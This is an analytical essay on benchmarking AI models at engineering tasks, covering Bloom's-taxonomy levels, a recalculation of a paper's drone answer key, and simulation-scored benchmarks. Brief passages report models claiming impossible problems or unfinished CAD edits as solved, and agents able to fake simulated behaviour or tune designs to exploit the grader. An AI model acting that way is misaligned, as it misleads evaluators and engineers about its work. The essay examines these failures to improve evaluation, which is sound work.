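Research on students doesn't support a strict reading of Bloom's taxonomy, in which nobody can manage a level without first mastering those below it. *Probing Internal Assumptions of the Revised Bloom’s Taxonomy* reviews studies of the original version, in which a single underlying factor predicted students' performance in all six categories. Researchers also found direct links between non-adjacent categories, such as comprehension and analysis. The 2001 revision therefore adopted a looser hierarchy. *Chicken,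 eggs, and Bloom’s Taxonomy* reports that students can reach higher-order learning without building up factual knowledge first.

The revised Bloom's taxonomy puts creating above evaluating, also because of findings about students. Neema and colleagues reverse this order without offering data. They may still be right about engineering, because their Reflect level includes an agent's awareness of its own limits, which Bloom's evaluation level does not.

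Assigning questions to levels is also difficult in practice. *Probing Internal Assumptions* examined 940 questions from biology courses and standardised exams and found no clear relationship between a question's wording and the thinking it required. A template that begins "Explain why" therefore doesn't guarantee an Analyze question. The level also depends on what the student has seen before. If a teacher has handed out a list of accepted interpretations of a graph, a question about interpreting it becomes a test of memory. The same applies to a model whose training data included the question and its answer.

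Studies of language models disagree about whether performance declines at higher levels. *DepthCharge* (2026) summarises several that found a decline. In one, on repairing programs, models were 81% accurate when they could rely on remembered patterns and 43% accurate when small variations forced them to apply what they knew.

*Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found no steady decline from lower to higher levels. It tested 25 models on five of Bloom's levels and reported that they handled analysis better than some supposedly simpler tasks. The paper's explanation is that basic planning knowledge depends on the place, the institution and the date. Much engineering knowledge does too. Recalling which edition of an electrical code applies in a particular city may be harder for a model than calculating a stress, although the eAGI framework puts recall of codes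 at Level 1.

*STEMVerse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) labelled 20,374 science and mathematics problems by subject and Bloom level, and found an uneven pattern across small open models. *Almieyar-Oryx-BloomBench* (2026) also found an uneven pattern in models that work with images, and attributed it to training that favours associating meanings over recalling facts or creating things.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (Raimondi and Gabbrielli, 2026) identifies the Bloom level of a question from a model's internal activity. This shows that models represent the levels differently, but it is not enough to support the ladder, because a model could distinguish a recall question from a design question and be equally good at both.

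One engineering benchmark also suggests that a lower-level task can be harder for models than a higher-level one. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on trusses, the frameworks of straight bars used in bridges and roofs. All 13 correctly calculated the force in one bar, which is an Apply task. Only seven correctly identified the bars that carry no force in another truss. That task seems closer to Understand, because an engineer can often do it just by looking at how the bars meet. The two problems were picked to illustrate the range of difficulty, so they don't establish a trend.

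The same benchmark shows that judging work is partly a separate skill from doing it. The models that solved the most truss problems weren't necessarily the most reliable at judging students' solutions. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found that a model can spot the flaw in a problem and still report it as solved. Some replies gave figures for impossible states, such as the moment left in a structure by a load that would have made it collapse. Newer models rejected more of these problems in all five designs tested. For an engineering firm, an agent that notices a flaw and carries on is little better than one that misses it, so a Reflect question should score both whether the agent mentions the flaw and what it does about it.

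Much of the disagreement probably arises because each level covers a wide range of difficulty. Finding the shelf thickness that limits the sag to 3 mm is an inverse problem, so it belongs at Level 4 or above, but it takes one line of algebra. Predicting how air will circulate in the server room after a fan fails is a forward problem at Level 3, but it may take hours of simulation. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) labels difficulty separately for this reason, so an Apply question can be easy, medium or hard.

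A fair test of the order of the levels would keep the system and the physics the same and change only the level, as in the server-room questions. It would cover many systems, with several questions at each level. None of the engineering tests described here does this, so for now it is safer to treat the six levels as kinds of task and report a score for each. Eremenko's first criterion for engineering AGI was that an agent should reach the Reflect level, but an agent might write an excellent critique of a design and still get the thrust calculation wrong. To count as engineering AGI, it would also need good scores at the other five levels.

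### Testing mental faculties instead of tasks

General AGI frameworks divide ability by mental faculties, such as memory, perception and reasoning, rather than by level. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a theory of human intelligence to test ten of these, weighted equally. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. An engineer needs this ability on any project lasting months, but it has no level in the eAGI framework. However, *A Definition of AGI* deliberately leaves out specialist know-how, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a system can design a heat pump. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) also lists ten abilities. It treats awareness of one's own thinking as one of them, whereas Neema and colleagues put it at the highest level. Burnell and Kelly propose comparing each system with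 a representative sample of adults, but for engineering the comparison group would have to be engineers. The eAGI paper includes no human scores, so nobody could say whether an agent that scored 70% at Level 4 was better or worse than a new graduate.

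## Do the six-level framework's model answers pass an engineering check?

A score on any of the six levels is only as reliable as the answer key. Neema and colleagues give sample answers for a delivery drone but show little of the working. Anyone can check most of these answers with a calculator and a propeller maker's test data, and several are wrong.

The drone has four motors and weighs up to 12 kg at take-off, including 5 kg of cargo. Its 18x6 propellers are 18 inches across with a pitch of 6 inches, which is how far a propeller would move forward in one turn if it were cutting into something solid. The battery supplies 22.2 volts. The motors are rated at 380 Kv, so with nothing attached they spin at 380 rpm for each volt, and each may draw at most 25 amps.

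| Level | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "What is the thrust equation for a propeller in static air?" | T = C_T ρ n² D⁴ |
| 2 | "What are the propeller parameters in this design?" | 18-inch diameter, 6-inch pitch, fixed |
| 3 | What happens to thrust "if we increase the propeller diameter" to 20 inches at the same rpm? | About 52% more per motor |
| 4 | "Why could the drone's thrust be insufficient" at 12 kg and 7,500 rpm? | Each motor must produce 29.4 N but produces only 26.4 N |
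| 5 | "Recommend motor Kv and propeller size" for a 14 kg drone that hovers for 12 minutes on at most 22 A per motor | 340 Kv, 20x6 propellers, 19–21 A per motor, 12–14 minutes on a 12 Ah battery |
| 6 | What assumptions "may have contributed to the underperformance" of a fixed-wing drone at high altitude? | The designer relied on charts made for sea level |

The answers at Levels 1 and 2 are correct. In the thrust equation, ρ is the air density, n is the number of turns per second and D is the diameter. The thrust coefficient, C_T, depends mostly on blade shape, and the example doesn't give its value.

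### A bigger propeller

The Level 3 answer comes from the D⁴ in the equation, since (20/18)⁴ is 1.52. This works only if C_T stays the same, which it would if the new propeller were a scaled-up copy of the old one. But a scaled-up 18x6 would have a pitch of 6.7 inches, and the question doesn't mention pitch.

Real propellers often aren't scaled copies of one another. In *Performance Testing of Aero-Naut CAM Folding Propellers*, Dantsker, Caccamo and colleagues tested 40 propellers from one manufacturer and found different blade shapes even among those with the same pitch-to-diameter ratio. They concluded that an engineer has to test each propeller of interest individually.

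Hobbywing's *Load Performance Parameters* (2025), which reports bench tests by a maker of drone motors and propellers, shows how far off the D⁴ rule can be. On the same 340 Kv motor, an 18x6.1 propeller lifted 3,072 g at 5,158 rpm and a 19x5.7 lifted 3,112 g at 5,185 rpm. The rule predicts 24% more thrust from the larger propeller at equal rpm, but the difference was under 1% after adjusting for its slightly higher speed. The larger propeller also has a flatter pitch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diameter, but it gives reason to doubt another of the paper's sample answers, which suggests a 19-inch propeller to gain 10% more thrust.

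The Level 3 answer also leaves out the extra power the larger propeller needs. For a scaled copy at the same rpm, power rises with the fifth power of diameter, so going from 18 to 20 inches takes 69% more power ((20/18)⁵ ≈ 1.69). In Hobbywing's test of a 380 Kv motor with an 18x6.1 propeller, the motor drew 18 A at roughly the thrust needed to hover. Adding 69% brings that to about 30 A, well over the drone's limit of 25 A. The question is only about thrust, but an engineer who recommended the swap without mentioning the current would be giving bad advice.

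Another Level 3 question asks for the expected speed of the motor in this drone. The model answer is 380 × 22.2 = 8,436 rpm, which is the speed with no propeller attached. According to the paper's Level 1 answers, the formula applies only in that case. In Hobbywing's bench test, the 380 Kv motor reached 6,739 rpm at full throttle on 23 volts with an 18x6.1 propeller, while the formula gives 8,740 rpm. Thrust depends on the square of the speed, so using the formula's figure would overestimate the thrust by about 68%.

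### Can the drone lift itself?

The Level 4 answer gets the required thrust right. A 12 kg drone weighs 117.7 N, or 29.4 N per motor. The trouble is the available thrust of 26.4 N. At 7,500 rpm a propeller turns 125 times a second, and 18 inches is 0.4572 metres, so the answer implies

C_T = 26.4 / (1.225 × 125² × 0.4572⁴) ≈ 0.032

This is less than half of what similar propellers achieve. *UIUC Propeller Database* (Dantsker, 2022) compiles university tests of 18x8, 18x10 and 18x12 propellers but no 18x6, so the closest matches are Hobbywing's. Hobbywing's *MFP 18x6.0* (2026) lists 6,300 g of thrust at 7,460 rpm, which is about 62 N and gives a thrust coefficient of 0.075. The figures in Hobbywing's *MSC 18x6.1* (2026) give 0.078.

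A manufacturer may overstate its products' performance, but independent measurements also point to a much higher coefficient. Russell, Jung and colleagues (2016), in *Wind Tunnel and Hover Performance Test Results for Multicopter UAS Vehicles*, tested five commercial drones for NASA, with rotors 9.4 to 15 inches across. Their thrusts and rotor speeds give coefficients of about 0.07 to 0.10. These rotors are smaller than the example's, so they don't settle the exact value for an 18x6, but even the lowest coefficient is more than twice 0.032.

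With a realistic coefficient, the drone at 7,500 rpm would have about twice the thrust it needs to take off, so the question asks the agent to explain a problem that doesn't exist. If an agent looked up the test data and pointed this out, its answer wouldn't match the key, but it would probably get the mark if it accepted the premise and blamed the propellers.

In practice, the drone's motors wouldn't reach 7,500 rpm. Hobbywing's similar motor and propeller reached at most 6,739 rpm, drawing 44.8 A. Current is the real limit on this drone. At 24.9 A, just inside the limit, the motor on the bench produced 3,668 g of thrust. Hovering takes 3,000 g per motor, which leaves a margin of only about 22% for climbing, steering and handling gusts of wind. A question about why the drone climbs poorly, with the current limit as the answer, would have been a good test of diagnosis.

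The paper does include a question about poor climbing, for which it suggests more pitch, more rpm, less weight or 20x6 propellers. Less weight would help, but more pitch or more rpm would draw more current, which the drone is already short of.

### Twelve minutes of hovering

The Level 5 answer recommends four 340 Kv motors with 20x6 propellers, each producing 34.3 N. That is exactly a quarter of the weight of a 14 kg drone, so the 19 to 21 A per motor must be the current while hovering. Four motors then draw 76 to 84 A between them, and the battery holds 12 amp-hours:

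12 / 84 × 60 = 8.6 minutes, and 12 / 76 × 60 = 9.5 minutes

The brief requires at least 12 minutes, and the answer gives 12 to 14. Hovering for 12 minutes at those currents would require a battery of 15.2 to 16.8 Ah, or 19 to 21 Ah to land with a fifth of the charge left.

The stated current may be wrong, but the flight time also looks too long. For a 12 Ah battery to last 12 minutes, each motor could draw only 15 A. An equation for hover power in another of the paper's answers gives about 1,630 W and 9.3 minutes for this design, assuming the same efficiencies as in that answer. The equation gives 14.0 minutes if the motors, propellers and battery have no losses, which is what the top of the claimed range would require.

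Hobbywing's bench data suggest the current estimate is, if anything, a little low. A 340 Kv motor with a 19x5.7 propeller drew 23.1 A to lift 3,550 g, just above the 3,500 g needed here. A 20-inch propeller should be somewhat more efficient, but the 22 A limit also looks tight.

A battery with the extra 3.2 to 4.8 Ah would weigh 0.6 to 1 kg more, at the 5 Ah per kilogram that the paper assumes elsewhere. The 14 kg limit already includes 6 kg of payload, so the designer would have to offset the heavier battery by lightening the frame, motors and wiring, or start again with a different design. The model answer skips this back-and-forth, which is a large part of what Level 5 is supposed to test.

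A second Level 5 question is to design a medical delivery drone that fits within a 0.7-metre square. The design in the answer has eight 16-inch propellers, mounted in pairs one above the other at four corners. Two 16-inch propellers side by side are 0.81 metres wide, so the drone doesn't fit unless the propellers overlap or are excluded from the footprint, and the answer mentions neither. The propellers also produce only 13.5 N each at 7,000 to 7,500 rpm, which implies a thrust coefficient of 0.03 or less. The error in the Level 4 answer may therefore not be isolated.

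### An answer with equations in it

The third Level 5 question is about a research drone that weighs 9 kg and hovers in the thin air at 3,000 metres. It asks for the design in SysML, and the expected answer includes requirements, parts, connections and equations. This is much closer to what an engineer would hand over, and it is also much easier to check. The two main equations are

P = T^(3/2) / (η √(2ρA)) and t = C V η_batt / P

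The first equation gives the power needed to hover, where T is the drone's weight in newtons, A is the total area swept by the propellers and η is the efficiency of the propulsion system. The second divides the battery's usable energy by that power. With the answer's values, T is 88.3 N, ρ is 0.9, A is 0.636 square metres and η is 0.7, so P is 1,108 W. The battery holds 10 Ah at 22.2 V and 95% of that energy is usable, so the drone can hover for 0.190 hours, or 11.4 minutes.

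The design therefore meets its requirement to hover for at least 10 minutes. But the same file lists the drone's hover endurance as 12 minutes, which contradicts the file's equations. Part of the gap arises because the file uses a propeller area slightly too small for four 18-inch propellers. Correcting the area raises the endurance to 11.6 minutes. A 10.5 Ah battery would close the gap and add about 100 g, which the design can accommodate because the listed parts total 8.25 kg.

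Another fault is that the second equation gives a time in hours, but the file labels the result in minutes. A program that ran the equations without checking units would read the endurance as 0.19 minutes and fail a design that meets its requirement. The file also gives a thrust of 22.5 N per rotor without labelling it as the hovering thrust or the maximum. If it is the maximum, the drone has only 2% more thrust than weight and could hardly hold its position in a breeze.

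The format wouldn't have exposed any of this by itself. The answer uses the notation of PlantUML, a program that draws diagrams from text but doesn't solve the equations in them, so somebody has to run the equations separately.

### What the mistakes mean for the framework

All three of the paper's Level 5 answers contain something that conflicts with the brief or with the rest of the answer. Neema and colleagues offer the questions as illustrations, so it would be unfair to treat this as a failed benchmark. They wrote the answers as text to make them easier to read. For real use, they want structured files that engineering software can check, and they propose scoring Level 5 designs by verifying that the constraints hold. This method would have caught the 12-minute error. The six levels don't depend on any of the numbers in these answers.

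The mistakes show how easily a wrong answer can go unnoticed in prose. "12–14 minutes" looks reasonable next to "12,000 mAh" and "19–21A" until someone does the division. A language model marking answers against this key would probably not do this calculation, since its job is to compare each answer with the key. It might then deduct marks from an agent that had correctly specified a 16.8 Ah battery.

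Recalculating an answer doesn't always expose an error, though. A script that used 0.032 as the thrust coefficient would confirm the Level 4 figure of 26.4 N. It took measurements of real propellers to show that the coefficient was wrong. So an evaluator who writes a checker needs a source for every constant, as well as the right equations.

Level 6 answers are even harder to check, because they contain few numbers. The one in the table is sound, but another, on replacing lithium-polymer batteries with lithium-sulfur ones, seems to contradict itself. It describes lithium-sulfur batteries as having a steeper voltage drop under load in one place and refers to their "flatter discharge" in another. Only a reader who knows about batteries, or who reads the whole answer closely, is likely to notice.

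A few errors in an answer key matter more as agents improve. If 5% of the key is wrong, an agent that gets everything right scores 95%, and one that happens to share the key's mistakes scores higher. The five best models in EngTrace, the template-based test, were only four points apart on its hardest problems, so a 5% error rate in the key could easily change their order. Evaluators could prevent many such errors by publishing a short calculation for every numerical answer, including units and sources for the constants, so that anyone who doubts a figure can run the calculation.

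## Can simulation score designs that have no single right answer?

A simulator can replace the answer key by calculating how a proposed design would behave. But somebody still has to decide what to measure, how much each measurement counts, and what score to give a design that does well on five requirements and badly on the sixth. The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 differ in these choices, which greatly affect the scores.

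### Replacing the answer key

EngDesign has 101 tasks in nine domains, including control, robotics, structures and analogue circuits. According to *Toward Engineering AGI*, each task has a description, a script that runs the simulation, a 100-point rubric, and a reference design that meets every requirement.

The model has to answer in a fixed form so that the script can read the design. One field holds the model's reasoning, and the others hold the design, such as controller settings or code. For a stirred tank like the one described earlier, the design fields might be Kp and an integral time. The script would build the control loop, simulate a one-degree rise, and measure the settling time, the final error and the peak heater signal. It then returns a pass or fail, a score out of 100, and a log of the measurements.

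Suppose the rubric gives 20 points for a stable controller, 30 for settling within 8 minutes, 25 for a final error of at most 10%, and 25 for a heater signal of at most 20. A proportional controller with a Kp of 6 is stable, settles in 5.7 minutes and needs a signal of 6, but its final error is 14%. It scores 75 points but fails the task, because a design must meet every requirement to pass.

The rubrics contain 473 such items, or nearly five per task. The ten robotics tasks have 68 items, but the 13 structural tasks have only 25, so a structural design can usually earn credit only in large steps.

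Graduate students and researchers wrote the tasks. Reviewers then checked that each script ran, handled unusual inputs and passed the reference design. Faculty in the relevant field judged whether the task was technically sound.

The 12 models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. Each model had three attempts at each task. OpenAI's o3 did best, passing on 34.4% of its attempts, while GPT-4o passed on 15.7%. Of the tasks that o3 passed at least once, it passed about three fifths on all three attempts. It did much better on robotics (63%) than on mechanical systems (24%). No model passed any of the five analogue circuit tasks, although the reference designs show that solutions exist.

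EngDesign also labelled the failures of three models by hand. Missing domain knowledge and broken constraints accounted for roughly 55 to 67% of the labels. Reusing memorised solutions without adapting them, and inventing facts or equations, made up another 25 to 30%. Arithmetic errors were at most 9%. The categories overlap, since a model may break a constraint because it lacks the relevant knowledge, and one failure could receive several labels. Even so, the small share of arithmetic errors suggests that a calculator alone would not have helped much.

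Results for newer models on all 101 tasks are hard to find. A later benchmark, Frontier-Eng, combines seven EngDesign problems into one task and ranks nine models on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Seed 2.0 Pro tied for first place, possibly because all three reached the maximum score. Claude Opus 4.6 came last. The ranking doesn't show how many of the seven problems each model solved, so it can't be compared with the 34.4%.

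### Scoring a design that could always be better

A pass mark suits a controller with fixed requirements, but it is less useful for a truss that could always be a little lighter. *Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Einsia AI in which the agent starts each of the 47 tasks with a working solution and tries to improve it. After every attempt, a verifier checks whether the solution still meets all the hard constraints and, if it does, scores it. The agent is graded on its best valid attempt.

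One task is to charge a lithium-ion cell as quickly as possible. The starting solution uses a constant current. The agent can instead choose a series of currents and the points at which to switch between them, and a simulator calculates the cell's charging time, temperature and ageing. A charging profile is invalid if it breaks the limits on voltage, temperature or lithium plating, a build-up of metal that damages the cell. The agent can't alter the simulator, and the score comes from the simulator's output, so the agent gains nothing by reporting a false result.

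Even here, people decide what "better" means. In another task, the agent writes a policy for a data centre that can postpone computing jobs, adjust its cooling and store energy in a battery. The score for each of four weather and electricity scenarios is

100 √(0.85C + 0.15W) − 5D − 0.5L

where C and W are the fractions by which the policy cuts carbon emissions and water use, D is the number of jobs it drops and L is the number that run late. A policy that cuts both carbon and water by 10% scores 31.6. One that cuts both by 12% scores 34.6, but if it has to drop one job to do so, its score falls to 29.6. The simulator calculates the savings and counts the dropped jobs, but the benchmark's creators decided that one dropped job outweighs those extra two percentage points. The operator of a real data centre might disagree.

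The 47 tasks use such different units that their scores can't be averaged, so Chi and colleagues rank the models on each task and average the ranks. GPT-5.4 came first with an average rank of 3.54 and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 3.63, a difference of about four places in total over the 47 tasks.

Ranks also don't show how much better one design is than another. Trusses weighing 1,000, 1,001 and 1,500 kg would rank first, second and third, although the first two are practically the same. An average rank can also change a lot between runs. GPT-5.4 originally averaged 5.68, in the lower part of the table, and reached first place only when Chi and colleagues ran it again. The paper reports no reruns of other models, so the final table compares GPT-5.4's second run with the other models' first runs.

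Chi and colleagues also count how often each model comes close to the best score, which recovers some of the information that ranks discard. Some scores are negative, so they first shift each task's scores so that the worst model gets 1. They then count a model as near-best if the best shifted score is at most 1.1 times its own. GPT-5.4 was near-best on 33 of the 47 tasks.

This measure is flawed because it depends on the units. If three models design trusses weighing 1,000, 1,010 and 1,100 kg, their shifted scores are 101, 91 and 1. The ratio of the first two is 1.11, so the second truss doesn't count as near-best, even though it is only 1% heavier than the first. If the weights were in tonnes, the shifted scores would be 1.1, 1.09 and 1, and the second truss would easily qualify. On a task scored from 0 to 1, such as the yield of a chemical reaction, even the worst model can count as near-best.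 Expressing each score relative to a known good solution would be better. The benchmark already does this for its factory-scheduling tasks, where it compares the agent's finishing time with the best known one.

A third measure is the win rate, the share of tasks on which a model beats the starting solution. Many of the starting solutions are easy to beat. The data centre's initial policy postpones no jobs, leaves the battery alone and provides only enough cooling to prevent a shutdown, and Chi and colleagues acknowledge that almost any sensible rule improves on it. When they gave the open model gpt-oss-120b 500 attempts per task, it made at least one improvement on all 47 tasks. Yet in the main comparison, with 100 attempts, its average rank works out at about 4.8, fifth of the nine models. A high win rate shows that an agent can use the verifier and improve on a weak design, but it gives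 little idea of whether a firm would want the result.

### Combining several requirements into one score

SimuVerity, the Simulink benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, has to combine far more measurements. Its 101 tasks cover ten domains, from battery and fluid systems to robotics and medical devices. For each task, experts ran a working reference system, recorded how it behaved, and used the record to write the specification and a set of test scenarios that the agents never see. The benchmark has 595 scenarios, about six per task.

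One task is to model a battery-powered axle for an electric vehicle, with a motor that can also slow the vehicle and recover energy. Marking starts with three gates. The agent must deliver a Simulink file, the file must load and run, and the model must pass a basic check of its functions, signals and results. A model that fails any gate scores zero. The others receive scores on up to six dimensions:

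| Dimension | What the tests check on the electric axle |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does the motor deliver the torque that the controller requests? |
| Output quality | Are the torque, currents and ride smooth? |
| Mechanism | Do the battery, motor and gears form a connected system in which current produces torque? |
| Control and causation | Does pressing the accelerator or brake change the speed as it should? |
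| Robustness | Does performance hold up when the driver accelerates hard and brakes lightly? |
| Dynamic response | How quickly does torque build up, and how quickly does energy recovery begin? |

The tests of mechanism and causation are there partly because a model could produce the right graph without any physics, if the agent stored a curve of the expected speed and played it back. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the axle again with less pressure on the accelerator and compare the two results, which would be identical if the curve were stored.

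The next problem is how to combine the six scores. With an ordinary average, excellence in one area can make up for failure in another. SimuVerity uses a weighted geometric mean instead, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on five dimensions and 0.1 on the sixth, all with equal weight:

- The ordinary average is (5 × 0.8 + 0.1) / 6 = 0.68.
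- The geometric mean is (0.8⁵ × 0.1)^(1/6) = 0.57.

If the weak dimension fell to zero, the ordinary average would still be 0.67, but the geometric mean would be zero.

This is sensible for engineering. One agent built a radar model with much the same layout as the reference system. The model passed all three gates and scored 64 out of 100 for dynamic response and 55 for output quality. But it couldn't properly estimate a target's distance or speed, which is the purpose of a radar, and it scored zero for accuracy and robustness. SimuVerity gave it an overall score of zero, whereas an ordinary equal-weight average would have given it 29.

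The radar was one of the seven models mentioned earlier that closely resembled the reference but scored zero. Five of the seven failed at one of the gates, and only the radar and a robot arm got through. The arm had a recognisable chain of joints from base to gripper, but there were faults in how the joints were driven and connected, and it scored zero on every dimension that applied to it. A model of a wheel loader scored 85, even though it replaced the reference's detailed physical parts with a few equations. A marker comparing diagrams would probably have ranked these models in the wrong order.

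When a design has no serious weakness, the choice of average hardly matters. The best agent's electric axle scored at or near 100 on four dimensions, 78 on mechanism and 72 on control. The geometric mean was 88.0, and the ordinary average would have been 88.9.

The weights matter more. Experts set them separately for each task, and for the axle they range from 0.10 for output quality to 0.25 for accuracy. A model with 0.1 for output quality and 0.8 for everything else would score 0.65 overall, but if the 0.1 were for accuracy instead, it would score 0.48. A simulator can't supply these weights, because they are judgements about what an axle is for. Still, two outside experts' ratings of a sample of models largely agreed with the final scores.

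Zhang and colleagues ran six agents three times on every task:

| Model | Score | File delivered | Model runs | Passes third gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.86 | 94.7% | 86.5% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.72 | 98.7% | 94.7% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28.40 | 97.0% | 88.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 25.01 | 89.8% | 80.9% | 53.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.98 | 96.0% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.60 | 30.4% | 13.5% | 6.3% |
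| Reference systems | 96.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Opus's models passed the gates about three quarters of the time, and those that passed averaged about 56 points. With ordinary averages, Opus would have scored 50.3, just behind GPT-5.5 at 50.7. The two agents are too close for either ranking to mean much, but how high their scores are depends on how strictly the benchmark treats a single weakness.

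The gates also help show where an agent fails, which a single average score for each field would hide. In power electronics, only 44% of the models Opus built passed all three gates, but those that passed averaged 58 points. In battery systems, 87% passed, but they averaged only 38. A developer would need to improve the agent's ability to build complete models in power electronics, and its ability to make complete models perform well in battery systems.

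### What agents gain from running simulations

Engineers rarely get a design right at the first attempt, so a fair test should let an agent simulate its design and revise it. EngDesign tried this with four models on 71 of its tasks. After each attempt, the model received its design, the score, the measurements and the log, and then proposed an improvement. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60% of the tasks, but no model passed the analogue circuit tasks.

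Part of that gain might have come just from having ten tries, and the results from Frontier-Eng show how hard it is to tell. Over 500 attempts per task, gpt-oss-120b made most of its improvements within about the first 30, and the chance that attempt t would set a new best result fell roughly in proportion to 1/t. The median number of improvements per task was seven.

Chi and colleagues treat this as a law of diminishing returns for agents that learn from feedback, but an agent that ignored the feedback could produce the same pattern. If it made 500 unrelated guesses of similar quality, the second guess would have a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. Adding these chances, and counting the first guess as a record, gives about seven records in 500 guesses on average.

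A different experiment gives better evidence that the agent built on its earlier work. Chi and colleagues allowed 256 attempts on each of ten tasks, either in one long run or divided among several shorter runs that started afresh. If the attempts were unrelated guesses, dividing them would make no difference. The single run reached 100% of the best result observed, while 16 runs of 16 attempts reached 91%. Four runs of 64 attempts reached 99%, so most of the benefit of a longer run came within the first 64 attempts.

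Zhang and colleagues tested the value of simulation on ten tasks where Opus 4.8 had done well. They let it build, inspect and compile models but not run them. Its average score fell from 78 to 8, and only 13% of its models passed the third gate. Because they chose tasks on which the agent had succeeded, the fall probably overstates the effect for a typical task, but it is far too large for the choice of tasks to explain all of it.

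Feedback creates another problem when the same simulator also determines the final score. In Frontier-Eng and in EngDesign's ten-round experiment, an agent can keep adjusting a design until the marking program accepts it, and may exploit an omission such as the tank model's missing thermometer delay. SimuVerity's agents can run as many simulations as they like, but they have to guess which conditions the evaluator will test. This is closer to an engineer's position, because customers will also use the product in conditions the engineer didn't simulate. But hiding the test conditions doesn't help if the simulator itself is wrong, because the agent and the evaluator both use Simulink.

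### Parts that have to change, fit together and carry a load

An engineer with a CAD model of a bracket may want to change its width, bolt it to something else or calculate its stresses. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tests whether AI-generated CAD models meet these needs. Eight AI models each wrote programs to generate the shapes of 300 parts from written briefs and pictures.

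Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid, but only 432 of those also met the engineering requirements, such as correct dimensions, the right number of holes and walls at least 1 mm thick. Counting every valid solid as a success would therefore have more than doubled the success rate. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer the newest, and each had a single attempt. An agent that could run its program and correct it would probably do better.

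The next test is to change a number in the program. If an engineer widens a flange, only the flange and the features meant to follow it should change. In one generated part, the setting for the flange's radius also controlled the base of a cone and the circle of bolt holes. The part was fine at its original size, but at the smallest radius its stress differed from the reference part's by a factor of about three (3.43 against 1.15 megapascals).

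Singh and Dubey found a more extreme case in an earlier *CADEngBench* with 40 tasks. CADCoder, a model specialised in CAD, produced valid geometry for 39 tasks, but only two of its programs still worked properly when the settings changed. Such a model would score highly on a test that checked each part at only one size.

For 164 of the 300 parts, Singh and colleagues also calculated how the generated and reference versions would respond to the same load. The solver failed in only five of 1,809 attempts, so completing the simulation would have been a very poor measure of success. In 573 cases, the evaluator couldn't divide the part into elements for the calculation or find where to apply the supports and loads. In another 554, the calculation finished but the part broke a limit or responded too differently from the reference. About a third of the comparable cases passed.

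This test has some of the same problems as an answer key, because it requires the part to behave like the reference. On the scale Singh and colleagues use, a part with half the reference's stress is as far from the reference as one with double the stress. That is reasonable if the brief calls for a particular shape. For an open-ended task such as the bookshelf, it could penalise a stronger design, so a simple limit on stress and sag would be fairer.

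The assembly test has a similar weakness. The models received pairs of parts and had to choose the surfaces that meet, name the joint type, and say where the joint sits and which way it moves. The evaluator then simulated the joint to check that it allowed the right motion and blocked all other motion. Across 960 requests, the models' first choice of surfaces was right 542 times, but they also got the joint type and the order of the parts right in only 143 of those. From start to finish, 11.5% of requests succeeded.

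Some of the failures may have been acceptable designs. Two parts fixed rigidly together often have several flat faces that could meet, and the source files record only the pair the original designer chose. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could correctly predict that the parts don't move and still lose the mark by choosing a different pair. They simulated only the joints that matched the record, so valid alternatives were never simulated. Every joint that the models specified correctly moved as intended, which suggests that the simulation added little to the comparison.

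### What a simulator doesn't notice

CADEngBench also tested models on editing existing parts, and they scored much higher on this task. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 70% of the edits and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 67%. Difficulty depended heavily on how the part was built. Among parts from one CAD archive, 247 of 248 edits succeeded when the part was a single independent body, but only 40 to 46% succeeded when building it involved joining, cutting or several bodies.

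The same two models did far worse in a study by the CAD company Autodesk. Perrett, Bouchard and McCarthy (2026), in *neuralCAD-Edit*, recruited ten designers with 8 to 13 years of experience and collected 192 editing requests from them. The designers typed a quarter of the requests. For the rest, they talked and pointed at the model on screen, and sometimes drew on it, as they would with a colleague. Each request then went to three AI models and to another professional designer, and five experts rated every result for how well it followed the request and for its quality. The experts accepted:

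| Editor | Valid CAD file | Accepted by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Another designer | 100% | 78% |
| GPT 5.2 | 99% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 5% |

GPT 5.2 therefore produced a usable file almost every time but made the edit the designer wanted only a quarter of the time. In one case, GPT 5.2 and Gemini both found the rotors and arms of a drone and copied them the right number of times, but put them in the wrong places and reported that the job was finished. The models could inspect and revise their work, so the failure wasn't simply due to a lack of opportunity to correct mistakes.

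The two studies used different parts and tools, but the main reason for the gap is probably the kind of request. In CADEngBench, every edit comes with a measurement that shows whether the part has changed correctly, and the model receives the program that built the part. In the Autodesk study, the model had to work out from a designer's words and gestures what needed to change. Simulation and measurement can show whether a design meets a requirement once somebody has written the requirement down precisely, but much of a designer's skill lies in working out what that requirement is.

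Automatic measures were a poor substitute for the experts' opinions. Perrett and colleagues calculated how much each edited shape overlapped with the requesting designer's edit. Even the second designer's edits had an average overlap of only 0.76 out of 1, and the experts accepted most of them, so an edit could often differ from the requesting designer's and still be legitimate. Language models did no better as judges. The experts accepted 25% of GPT 5.2's edits, while GPT 5.2 itself accepted 30% and Gemini 93%. McCarthy and Perrett (2026) conclude that human marking remains necessary until someone develops better measures.

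Human marking can miss errors too. The experts in this study rated each edit from seven pictures of the finished model, so they couldn't check its dimensions as a program could. A good test of editing would measure whatever the request specifies and have experts judge whether the result is what the designer meant.

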